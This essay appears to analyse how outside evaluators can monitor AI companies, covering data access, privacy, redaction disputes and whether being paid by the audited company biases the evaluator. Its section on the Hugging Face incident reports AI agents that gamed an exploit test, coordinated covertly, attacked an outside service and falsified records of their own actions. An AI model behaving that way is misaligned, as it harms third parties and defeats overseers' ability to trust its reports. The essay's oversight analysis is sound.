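To check the refunds, the monitor can send identical complaints under different names. If the true refusal rates are 20% and 25%, she needs about 1,100 messages per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A gap in her results would be good evidence of unequal treatment. If she finds none, the chatbot might still discriminate in situations she hasn't tried, as the white-box study of bias suggests. If she suspects that the retailer recognises her test accounts and treats them better, she also needs the logs.

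Testing cannot answer the question about drug doses, because it concerns what real people asked. If the company searches the logs for the monitor, she has to choose the classifier and draw any random sample herself. Otherwise, she can only check the company's calculations.

Answering the question about training, which METR raised in its October proposals, requires the deepest access. Saved versions of the model let the monitor compare the model's behaviour before and after training. The reward records show what the training encouraged, and the monitoring records show whether the alarms stopped while the misbehaviour continued. These records could be misleading if the company also changed its monitoring system that week, which a member of staff might mention. In November, OpenAI gave METR much of this access for a single training run. Access to activations might also help, but the experiments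 so far don't show that it is essential.

### An experiment that could settle the dispute

Researchers could set up a mock company with a large language model containing planted faults, fault-free copies of the model, realistic but invented usage logs, internal documents, and people playing the staff. They would randomly assign auditors to one of five levels of access. The first level would give only the interface. The second would add the model's raw reasoning and remove its safeguards, the third would add its internals, the fourth would add its training data, and the fifth would add logs, documents and interviews. Every auditor would get the same time and computing power. The researchers would count the faults each auditor found and the false alarms each raised, then repeat the exercise with twice the time.

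The experiment would need about 60 audits at each level of access, or 300 in all, to have an 80% chance of telling a 35% success rate from a 60% one. There are too few evaluation organisations to do that many, so AI agents would have to do most of the audits, with human teams repeating some to check that the levels ranked in the same order. Planted faults may also be easier to find than accidental ones.

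A cheaper version could run inside a real company. An embedded assessor would start with the public interface and gain one level of access at a time, ending with staff interviews. She would write down her conclusions before each new level. Developers would have a good argument for keeping the later levels closed if her conclusions hardly changed after the first few. But if an interview in the last week overturned her conclusions, developers would struggle to justify limiting interviews to approved employees.

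## Confidentiality and control over what is published

An evaluator with more access sees more information that the company can reasonably ask her to keep confidential. Suppose she finds that the furniture retailer's chatbot gives out other customers' addresses whenever a user types a certain phrase. Her draft report quotes a real conversation, explains how the retailer's filter works, prints the phrase, and mentions that a manager had known about the fault since March. The retailer wants her to remove all four details.

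| Detail | What secrecy protects | Whom publication could hurt | How long secrecy is justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation | Users' privacy | The customer whose address appears in it | Indefinitely, unless the customer agrees |
| How the filter works | A trade secret | The retailer, if a competitor copies the design | As long as competitors don't know it |
| The phrase | Security | Every customer whose address the chatbot can look up | Until someone fixes the fault |
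| What the manager knew | The retailer's reputation | The retailer and the manager | Not at all |

Privacy, trade secrets and security can justify removing a detail, but rarely a whole finding. The evaluator can still tell the public that the chatbot reveals addresses. Publishing the date in March would only embarrass the retailer, and customers may need it to decide whether to trust the chatbot again. If the date is wrong, the retailer should be able to have it corrected, which is different from having it removed.

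Trade secrets cause the hardest arguments. A person who knew of past dealings between AI companies and evaluators told Reuters that the information needed to judge a model's risk can overlap with what the companies consider crucial intellectual property. For instance, a rival could copy the way a developer rewards its model in training, but those details are also some of the best evidence of what the model learned to do. One rough test of a confidentiality claim is whether the company would also withhold the detail if it were flattering. A developer that quotes its models' private reasoning in its own announcements has a weak case for removing similar quotations from an evaluator's report.

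Security findings usually need to stay secret only for a while. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in other companies' software, normally gives the maker 90 days before publishing. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI says it has patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards that METR and Redwood found in the summer of 2026. The case for withholding the details is therefore weaker than it was in August, though it would still be strong if other developers' monitors had the same flaws.

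### Why a company can't simply hand over its logs

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and few expect a stranger to read the messages. Under the EU's data protection law, a company needs a legal ground for giving personal data to anyone else. A developer has even less freedom when a retailer uses its model in a chatbot for customers. The law treats the retailer as the "controller" of the customers' messages and the developer as a "processor", which has to follow the retailer's instructions. An evaluator could get the messages from the developer only if the retailer agreed or a law required it. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 bars some services from disclosing the contents of users' messages without consent, but it is unclear how far the act covers chatbots.

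A developer can't give a monitor messages it didn't store. As of 2025, OpenAI normally kept business customers' traffic for up to 30 days to look for abuse, but offered approved customers "zero data retention", under which it didn't store their messages. A developer could screen such messages as they pass through and keep only a count of the alarms, but nobody could check later whether an alarm was real. The customer may have its own copy, so a retailer, for example, could give an evaluator records that the developer lacks. A monitor who reports that she found no serious harm should also report how much of the traffic left no record.

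Outsiders can sometimes get logs through a court. In November 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to give a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, to news organisations that were suing it over copyright. A district judge upheld the order in January 2026. The plaintiffs' lawyers and experts have to keep the conversations confidential. A monitor would have to do roughly the same, but one invited by the company cannot rely on a court to compel access.

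Removing names gives only limited protection. In 2006, the internet company AOL released about 20 million search queries with numbers in place of users' names, and reporters at The New York Times soon identified a woman in Georgia from her searches. A long conversation with a chatbot can reveal far more than a few searches.

### Checking conversations without copying them

**On-site review** is the simplest protection. The monitor reads the records on the company's computers and takes no copies home. In the summer test at OpenAI, METR's and Redwood's researchers had an escort and used devices that "never left the premises", The Straits Times reported. The monitor still sees the records in full, so this protects users only if she is discreet. It also takes staff time on both sides, and she can't recheck a quotation after she leaves. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, *Brief independent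 investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), has a few gaps of this kind, including a quotation that the researchers could no longer match to a particular agent. Developers have allowed on-site review of their most capable models, but the reviewers mostly studied agents in tests or at work inside the company, rather than the public's conversations.

**Secure enclaves** hide the conversations from the monitor too. An enclave is a protected part of a processor that keeps data encrypted in memory and can issue a signed statement of which program it is running. The company puts in its logs, the monitor puts in her classifier, and only an agreed result comes out, such as the number of conversations about drug doses. In 2024, Zhu and colleagues measured a slowdown of less than 7% for typical language-model queries on Nvidia's H100 chips. Evaluators have little experience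 with enclaves. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, ran a trial with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute, but used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, as a stand-in.

Enclaves are vulnerable when the company owns the machine. In 2025, university researchers showed that someone with physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment could extract secret keys from the processors that run enclaves and forge the signed statement. A monitor who doesn't trust the company would want the machine in a building the company doesn't control.

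**Automated summaries** have been used most on large models. Anthropic's Clio, which Tamkin and colleagues described in 2024, has a language model summarise each conversation without private details, then groups similar summaries and discards any group that comes from too few users. Anthropic ran it on a million Claude conversations for about $50 per 100,000. In 2025, Chatterji and colleagues, a team of OpenAI staff and outside economists, used automated classifiers to study about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations. They did not read users' messages and instead checked the classifiers on a public collection of chats.

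The rule that protects users also hides rare harms. In the earlier example, 100 of a model's 10 million daily conversations were seriously harmful. A random million would contain about 10 of them, and a summary that discarded every group of fewer than 50 users would leave them out. The company could instead publish every count with some random noise added, a technique called differential privacy. With one common type of noise, the published count is within

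$$\frac{\ln 20}{\varepsilon}$$

of the true one 95% of the time. Here $\varepsilon$ limits how much any single conversation can affect the result, so a smaller value gives more privacy. If $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the margin is about 30. That is negligible for a count of 10,000, but a monitor couldn't tell 10 harmful conversations from none.

**Cryptographic proofs** address the worry that the company's answers are false. With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer can show that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing the model's weights. In 2024, Sun, Li and Zhang generated such proofs for a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes each. If each took the full 15 minutes, proving 10 million answers a day would require more than 100,000 machines running continuously, while proving a random sample of 1,000 a day would require about 11. Frontier models are probably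 much larger, and no developer is known to have used the method in an outside audit of one.

A company can prove with little computation that nobody has changed a record. It computes a fingerprint of each log, a short number that changes if anyone edits the text, then combines the day's fingerprints in pairs until one remains and gives that one to the monitor. To check any of 10 million records later, the monitor needs the record and 24 other fingerprints, which take up less than a kilobyte. But the company could have left out a conversation before computing the fingerprints, and a record can be false from the start. During the Hugging Face attack, agents falsified some records of their own actions.

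With any of these methods, a monitor still has to read some conversations, because somebody has to check what a classifier flags. In a practical arrangement, her classifier would run over all the stored traffic on the company's servers, and she would read a few hundred flagged conversations on site with the names removed.

### Who approves the report

An evaluator who receives non-public information normally signs a non-disclosure agreement, a contract that forbids her to share it. Such contracts are routine in business, but they can give a company power over which conclusions an evaluator publishes, since her conclusions may depend on the confidential information.

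METR disclosed in its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. The two sides had an informal understanding that OpenAI was checking for confidential information, not approving conclusions about safety. METR changed no conclusions because of the review, and it was free to publish anything that depended only on public information. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight", although it thought evaluations on these terms were worth trying.

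An informal understanding of this kind is hard to judge because nobody knows whether the company would honour it after a damning finding. METR concluded, partly from incidents that OpenAI had shared with it, that OpenAI would probably notice more serious misbehaviour, a favourable conclusion that OpenAI had no reason to block. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that evaluators find a serious problem in 30 of 100 reviews and companies quietly block half of those 30 reports. The public sees 85 reports, 15 of which describe a serious problem, and concludes that the rate is about 18% when it is really 30%.

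In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both publicly endorsed evaluators' editorial independence. But two people with knowledge of the talks told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, the companies were seeking strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators could publish. One person said Anthropic's position with some evaluators seemed to have changed by 8 October. Reuters also saw an existing contract that could bar an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the AI company's consent.

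Anthropic replied that the description wasn't accurate for all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. But METR and Redwood didn't have the right to disclose this in the summer test of OpenAI's monitors, so OpenAI hadn't always followed that practice.

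These replies don't necessarily contradict the anonymous sources. A company can sincerely claim only the right to remove confidential information while defining "confidential" so broadly that it can remove almost anything. People in a negotiation also have reasons to make the other side sound unreasonable.

To prevent leaks, the companies also discussed having their employees observe embedded teams at work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, according to Reuters. An observer would protect secrets, but staff would probably be less candid in front of one. The ban seems reasonable for an individual researcher, but if it applied to whole organisations, METR couldn't repeat its assessment of four companies at once.

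### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The test, ExploitGym, included many tasks that nobody could complete as intended. Agents looking for a way to cheat found they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. METR found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. The attack involved about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI took at least a week after the first signs of misbehaviour to realise that its own models were responsible.

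OpenAI let three outsiders investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood. The two sides agreed on seven questions on 29 July, and the researchers began that evening. Six closely resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations, and covered the models involved, their instructions, what they did and why, and whether they collaborated or hid their actions. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. This was worth asking because the test's makers estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible, but it was also the most likely to produce a partial excuse. The agreement left out three of METR's other questions: whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse, and how training had produced the behaviour.

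The researchers had planned to spend two days on site, but came back twice because they didn't have enough data:

| Visit | Records of individual agents | Share of the agents' relevant activity |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 at first, then about 200 more | Unknown at the time |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | Roughly 30%, by OpenAI's later estimate |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | A little over 90% |

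OpenAI had chosen the early records by searching for signs of the break-in, so those records couldn't show how much was missing. During the second visit, the researchers drew 100 random messages from the agents' message board. Fifteen were about Hugging Face, and the researchers could match only three of those to an agent in their records. For the third visit, OpenAI searched for every agent that had used the board. This time the researchers traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that produced them.

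The researchers learned from the extra data, on their third visit, that agents had successfully falsified records of their own actions. A report published after the planned two days would have missed this. The falsification happened in at least 7% of the records. The cases the researchers found were small tests, but they couldn't rule out better-hidden ones.

OpenAI deserves some credit for the extra visits, which it didn't have to allow. It had turned down a request for broader data on 3 August because collecting the data would take too long, and the researchers had agreed to go ahead as long as they could describe what was missing. Their next draft described the missing data, and OpenAI then assembled the fuller set, probably in part because that description might be published.

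Confidentiality may also have affected how the researchers analysed the data. They used about $400,000 of free credits to have OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol read most of the material, but about 5% of the attacking agents ran on the same model. One analysis agent described an attacker's disguised change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was malicious and deceptive. The researchers saw no clear case of their analysis agents lying, but weren't confident that they would have noticed. If they had been able to take the records away, they could have compared the results with those of another developer's model, though OpenAI would presumably never agree to let a competitor's model read the records.

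OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the engagement. It removed some context on how the main model had been trained and used, which makes it harder for readers to judge whether other models might behave the same way. It also allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, although the private version had more than 100. The researchers paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases.

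OpenAI also commented on matters other than confidentiality, and the researchers changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response. They acknowledged in a footnote that the risk of deterring future invitations influenced their editing. Readers can't see the earlier drafts, so they can't tell whether the original tone was unfair.

Even on these terms, the investigation told the public a lot. The Decoder had reported that the attackers' goal was to steal test solutions. METR found that they were mainly trying to learn how the test would score them, since many already believed their tasks were impossible. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the outside investigators' report was 91 pages long and OpenAI's own, published the same day, was 37. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*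 reports that METR was also investigating incidents at Anthropic by October, so the terms of this first case may well serve as a precedent.

### The three dismissals

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, its main technical contact for the investigation, along with Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was because of how he had communicated with METR, but did not specify what he had said or put anything in writing. He added that "talking to METR was my job," in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes OpenAI actually fired him for warning that developers were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

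KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) describes Balesni and Wang's own accounts. Balesni said OpenAI told him that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. Wang said OpenAI had dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She wrote that she had once needed the access for her work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove it.

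OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired had each broken clear policies on sensitive information more than once. It told NPR, whose report KJZZ carried, that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, OpenAI's research leaders wrote on 9 October that an investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had described in their public letter. The research leaders denied that OpenAI had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and declined to discuss details because they considered individual employment matters private. The researchers' letter had asked OpenAI to keep working with outside evaluators and to protect open discussion with them, and OpenAI said it agreed.

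OpenAI may have had good grounds for the dismissals. A company has to be able to dismiss someone who misuses confidential information, and privacy is a normal reason not to discuss it in public. But OpenAI has published no evidence that an outsider could check, and METR declined to comment. Other employees don't know what Korbak did wrong, if anything, so the next person to act as a technical contact will probably refuse to answer any question that a lawyer hasn't cleared. That would make investigations slower and less informative.

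A written protocol would reduce that risk. Before evaluators arrive, the company would list what its contact may share, name someone to decide doubtful cases within a day, and record those decisions. An employee who followed the protocol couldn't later be accused of leaking, and the company could cite the protocol if someone ignored it. American law is of limited help. It protects people from trade-secret claims if they confidentially tell a government official or a lawyer about a suspected breach of the law, but METR is neither, and much of what an evaluator wants to know isn't evidence of a crime.

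### Rules for disputed passages

**Correction without a veto** means that the company sees the draft and can point out mistakes, but the evaluator decides what to change. An opinion column in Financial Express similarly argues that correcting facts is not editorial control and that a dispute over wording shouldn't bury a finding. In American air-crash investigations, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) lets airlines and manufacturers help establish the facts and propose findings, but writes the report itself. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong wanted AI companies to give investigators the level of access the NTSB has. But the NTSB has legal powers, whereas an evaluator who wants to be invited back may give in to the company even if the company has no veto. Publishing the company's comments alongside the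 report would let readers see what it had asked for.

**Visible redactions** are easy to adopt, and OpenAI accepted a version of them in the Hugging Face report and in its November pilots with Apollo and Transluce. Each gap should be labelled with the reason for it and the evaluator's view of whether it matters. Having to give a reason can discourage unjustified redactions, since a retailer would look foolish if it blacked out the month of March and called it a trade secret. But readers still can't see what is missing, and a company determined to hide something may accept the embarrassment.

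A **neutral referee** could decide whether a redaction is justified. The same Financial Express column proposes that a reviewer with security expertise assess details that could enable harm. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has long played a similar role for software flaws. It passes a reported flaw to the maker and normally publishes it after 45 days, even if the maker hasn't fixed it. A referee for AI reports would need a similar deadline, because otherwise a company could win most disputes by prolonging them. The referee would also need access to the disputed information and no ties to either side, but most people who understand frontier models have ties to the companies that build them.

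An unredacted copy of the report lets at least one outside authority see all the findings. In Europe's audits of online platforms, regulators already receive the full text and the public gets a redacted one. Under OpenAI's arrangement with Transluce, the complete findings go to a committee of the OpenAI foundation's board. That committee can overrule the managers who asked for a redaction, but its members may also want to protect OpenAI. A regulator is a better recipient if it has the staff to read the report and the power to act on it. A second copy also increases the risk of theft, so neither copy should include users' conversations.

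If the retailer's evaluator worked under all four rules, she would remove the conversation from every copy and hold back the phrase until the retailer had fixed the fault or the deadline had passed. The referee would decide how much she could write about the filter, and the regulator would receive the full explanation with her report. She would check any evidence that the manager had learned of the fault later than March. The retailer could publish its objections, but it couldn't remove the date.

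## Whether being paid by the company biases the monitor

Publication rules can stop the furniture retailer from deleting March from an evaluator's report, but the evaluator could still leave it out herself because she hopes the retailer will hire her again next year. Readers would see no redaction, and the retailer might never have asked her to omit anything.

Critics of company-paid monitoring worry that the payment will often bias evaluators. Defenders reply that an evaluator's reputation is worth more to her than any one client. Either side could be right about a particular evaluator, depending on what she has to gain and lose.

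### When leniency pays

An evaluator who finds something bad can report it plainly, which may cost her the client, or soften it, which may cost her reputation if somebody finds out. If she cares only about money, leniency pays when

$$\frac{\Delta p \times \pi}{1-\delta} > q \times L$$

On the left, $\pi$ is her yearly profit from the client, and $\Delta p$ is how much an adverse report raises the chance of losing that client. The discount factor $\delta$ is how much she values a dollar next year relative to one this year. On the right, $q$ is the chance that someone exposes her leniency, and $L$ is what exposure would cost her.

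Suppose, for illustration, that a monitor makes $0.5 million a year in profit from a client, an adverse report raises the chance of losing the client by 40 percentage points, and her discount factor is 0.8. Her future profit from the client is worth $0.5/(1-0.8) = 2.5$ million dollars today, so reporting honestly costs her an average of 40% of that, or $1 million. If softening the report carries a 5% chance of exposure, and exposure would cost her $10 million, the expected penalty is $0.5 million, so she comes out ahead by softening it.

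Small changes in her situation can reverse the answer:

| Evaluator's situation | Expected cost of honesty | Chance of exposure needed to deter leniency |
|---|---|---|
| As above | $1 million | 10% |
| The client values criticism, so an adverse report raises the chance of losing it by only 10 points | $0.25 million | 2.5% |
| She also makes $1 million a year selling the client software | $3 million | 30% |
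| Her firm is small and has only $2 million to lose | $1 million | 50% |

A large, well-known evaluator whose client tolerates unfavorable findings should therefore be fairly reliable. A new firm that depends on one developer's contracts is likely to be much less reliable, and the risk of exposure doesn't deter it much because it has so little to lose. Confidentiality makes bias harder to expose because outsiders can't compare the report with the evidence.

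The model leaves out conscience, which matters in a field where many people took the job because they worry about AI. It also leaves out the company's choice of evaluator. Suppose five honest evaluators disagree about how many wrong refunds make a chatbot unsafe, and the retailer hires the one with the most relaxed view. The public gets a lenient report even though the evaluator didn't soften any findings.

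### The trial in Gujarat

The best evidence on auditors paid by the companies they audit comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures the pollution, and sends the results to the plant and the state regulator.

The written rules for auditors were strict. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. Yet plants that disclosed what they paid reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

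Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year trial that they ran with the regulator at 473 plants. For a randomly chosen half, they changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
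- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more.

Near the end of the trial, the engineers also made unannounced visits to a sample of plants still under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of readings for airborne particles at those plants were over the legal limit, but the engineers found that 59% were. Auditors had reported nearly three-quarters of the readings as just under the limit, where they would look plausible and attract little attention.

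Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as legal. The new system cut this by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at plants that hadn't hired them, so the improvement didn't come just from attracting more honest firms. In Gujarat, at least, most of the false reporting disappeared when the incentives changed, though Duflo and colleagues mention psychologists who think auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

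Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. For one common measure of water pollution, that would be a drop of roughly 43 milligrams per litre. The average reading was 191 and the legal limit was 30, so even this substantial reduction would leave a typical offender well over the limit, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. The estimate also depends partly on a few extreme readings at plants under the old system. Capping the highest 1% of readings nearly halves the estimate, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

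The results can't all be credited to the change in who paid, because the trial tested it as a package with repeat measurements, bonuses and a near doubling of the typical fee. The pollution that auditors reported jumped once the bonuses started, which suggests that the bonuses helped independently, but the researchers didn't randomize when they began. The trial shows that a badly designed audit market can produce mostly worthless reports and that better incentives can fix it, but not how much would have changed if the plants had only stopped paying the auditors.

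AI companies also have different motives from Gujarat's plant owners, who had to submit a report and mostly wanted a cheap one that kept the regulator away. An AI company that volunteers for an assessment wants people to believe the result. But an evaluator's judgement that a risk is "low" is harder to recheck than a chimney reading, which an engineer can compare with another taken ten days later.

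### Bond ratings before and after 1974

Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. They once charged the investors who used the grades, but later began charging the borrowers, known as issuers. Moody's made the change in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) in July 1974, so for four years Moody's charged issuers while S&P still charged investors.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares Moody's and S&P's grades for the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Before S&P began charging issuers, Moody's gave the higher grades. Afterwards, S&P's grades rose until the difference disappeared. Moody's was grading the same bonds throughout, so a general improvement in the economy can't explain the rise.

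S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a rating category, as if one bond in five had moved up a whole category. This reduced the interest rate on a typical bond by about 0.1 percentage points, saving the issuer $51,000 a year at 1974 prices. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating.

That last result is the strongest evidence of bias. Higher grades might have been more accurate if S&P had been too strict before 1974, or if issuers gave it more information once they were customers. But it isn't obvious why better information would help only the issuers with whom S&P had the greatest conflict of interest. The bias seems real, though much smaller than the false reporting in Gujarat.

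The Progressive Policy Institute (2020), an American think tank, defended charging issuers for credit ratings, concluding that it "produces a stronger and less biased signal" than the alternatives. It found that even among mortgage-backed securities and similar investments in the 2008 financial crisis, those with better ratings defaulted less often over ten years. This only shows that the agencies ranked the investments in roughly the right order. They could still have rated all of them too highly, making some risky investments look safe.

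Having someone else pay can also replace one bias with another. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, studied Egan-Jones, a rating agency that investors pay, and found that it tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Financial rules require some investors to hold more capital against poorly rated bonds, so those investors also wanted generous ratings. Similarly, an AI deployer such as the retailer might welcome a lenient report on a fault that harms only other people, so letting it pay the monitor could introduce a new bias.

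### Factory audits by who paid

Clothing brands and other multinational companies send auditors to the factories that supply them, to check for problems such as child labour and locked fire exits. Either the brand or the factory pays for the audit. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits, all carried out by one large auditing company, covering almost 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries.

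Short and colleagues found that auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid, an average of 5.9 instead of 6.5. They compared audits of the same factory over time and adjusted for many factors, including the audit team's size and training and whether the visit was announced. But nobody assigned the payer at random. A factory may be more willing to pay for an audit just after it has fixed its problems, in which case the lower count might be accurate. The payer was also only a control variable in the study, which was mainly about the auditors.

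Auditors reported 4% fewer violations when a member of the team had audited the factory before. All-female teams reported 6% more than all-male teams, and each extra training course taken by the most trained member was associated with 0.14 more violations. Changing who paid made about as much difference as four training courses, if the estimate is even roughly right. If the fee is a concern, sending the same people back every year should be too, since that could affect even an evaluator who charges nothing.

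### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Enron's collapse in 2001 is probably the most famous case against letting companies pay their auditors. Enron had hidden debts and inflated its profits, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work.

An Andersen spokesman told the Los Angeles Times (2002) that the audit fee reflected Enron's size and complexity. This was partly fair, because more complicated companies need more auditing. But the other nine companies in the Fortune 500's top ten paid an average of $14.5 million, and only Citigroup, a far larger financial business, paid more than Enron.

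In February 2001, Andersen's staff discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, including their concerns about its finance chief, who was making money from a partnership that did business with the company. They estimated that Enron's fees could reach $100 million a year and concluded that Andersen could manage the risks, Fox News (2015) reports. When critics later brought up the $100 million, Andersen's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, dismissed the idea that it had made his firm less vigilant, according to the business magazine CFO.

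Berardino had a point, because Enron supplied less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9 billion a year. If Andersen kept a fifth of Enron's $52 million as profit, the expected cost of honesty was about $21 million under the model above. If the firm was worth, for illustration, $5 billion, even a 0.5% chance of ruin meant an expected loss of $25 million, which should have outweighed the cost of honesty.

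A jury convicted Andersen in 2002 over its handling of the Enron audit, and the firm gave up its American accounting licences. The Supreme Court later overturned the conviction, but by then the firm's reputation was too damaged for it to return as a viable business, as The Washington Times notes.

So Andersen had every reason to protect its reputation, but this didn't save it. One likely explanation is that losing Enron as a client would have been a disaster for the partners in Houston, whereas the damage from a scandal would be spread across the whole firm, with its tens of thousands of employees. An AI evaluation company could have the same problem if it pays each team leader according to the contracts she keeps. But Enron is a single case, chosen because it ended badly, so we can't tell from it how often large fees lead to weak audits.

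### Why the fee may matter less than critics think

Studies of the fees companies pay their auditors have produced mixed results. In 2002, Frankel, Johnson and Nelson found that American companies that bought more non-audit services from their auditors showed more signs of manipulating their reported profits. The same year, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam found that auditors who earned more from financially distressed clients were no less likely to warn that those clients might fail. In 2004, Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz found that companies that bought tax services from their auditor had to correct their accounts less often, perhaps because the auditor had learned more about them. They also found that companies that bought certain unspecified services had to correct their accounts more often.

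These studies are reassuring about whether larger fees bias auditors, but much less so about whether being paid by the client does. Every company in them paid its own auditor, so the studies can't show how strict the auditors would have been if someone else had hired them.

Financial auditors also work under pressures that barely exist in AI. Investors can sue an auditor who missed a fraud and cite the accounting rules she broke. AI evaluators have no agreed rules to follow, and the federal IVO bill would shield licensed evaluators from most lawsuits over catastrophes.

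Reputation works best when failures come to light soon and people can tell whose fault they were. In 2012, a fire at a factory in Pakistan killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked exits and barred windows. Short and colleagues recount that auditors had certified the factory's working conditions only weeks earlier. The fire made it clear that the audit had been poor, but only after the workers had died. A lenient report on an AI model might go unnoticed for years if nothing goes wrong, or if the company never connects an accident with the fault the evaluator played down.

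### Scale AI

In February 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, the government body since renamed CAISI, picked the private company Scale AI as the first outside evaluator authorised to assess models on its behalf. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* presents the arrangement as a way to offer testing to companies of all sizes. Under the plan Scale AI announced, the two would develop tests together, and developers could choose to have their models tested and to share the results with safety institutes in several countries.

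Scale's main business was preparing data that AI developers use to train their models, so it had a commercial relationship with some of the companies whose models it might test. A poor result could also reflect badly on data that Scale had sold.

In June 2025, four months after the government chose Scale as an evaluator, Meta bought 49% of the company for $14.3 billion. Meta is an AI developer and had been a Scale customer since 2019. Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work. Scale's interim chief executive, Jason Droege, said that Scale would treat Meta like any other customer and that Meta had no "preferential access" (Bloomberg Law, *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup's Independence After Meta Deal*, 2025). Meta's shares carry no votes, which limits its formal control, but Scale's managers would still know that Meta was their largest investor when they graded its models.

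Other customers apparently weren't convinced. The newsletter Data Phoenix relayed reports that Google and OpenAI were looking for other data suppliers. If those reports are right, damage to its reputation did hurt Scale. But Google would have been worried about its secrets reaching Meta, and that kind of pressure doesn't protect the public from a generous assessment of Meta's models. South Korea's AI Safety Institute signed an agreement in October 2025 to work with Scale on evaluation, according to Scale AI (2025), so the Meta deal evidently didn't end Scale's work with governments.

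There is no public evidence that Scale softened a test for Meta or anyone else. But the case shows that government selection doesn't guarantee an evaluator will stay independent. An institute that picks an evaluator needs to check the evaluator's owners and customers regularly, and to be able to drop the evaluator when they change.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

In November 2024, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The leading models of the time solved less than 2% of them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved just over 25%, and the public learned the same day that OpenAI had paid for the problems.

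A post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, drew attention to the funding and pointed out that many of the people who worked on the problems hadn't known about it. Fortune (2025) reports that Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and told critics that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding earlier.

*Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes Epoch AI's terms with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems, and can see all of them and the solutions to all but 50. Epoch can test any company's models and publish the results without asking, but needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems. It also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, which it requested before the November announcement and received only shortly before the o3 announcement. Epoch admits that it could have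 told the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring their work, since the contract allowed it.

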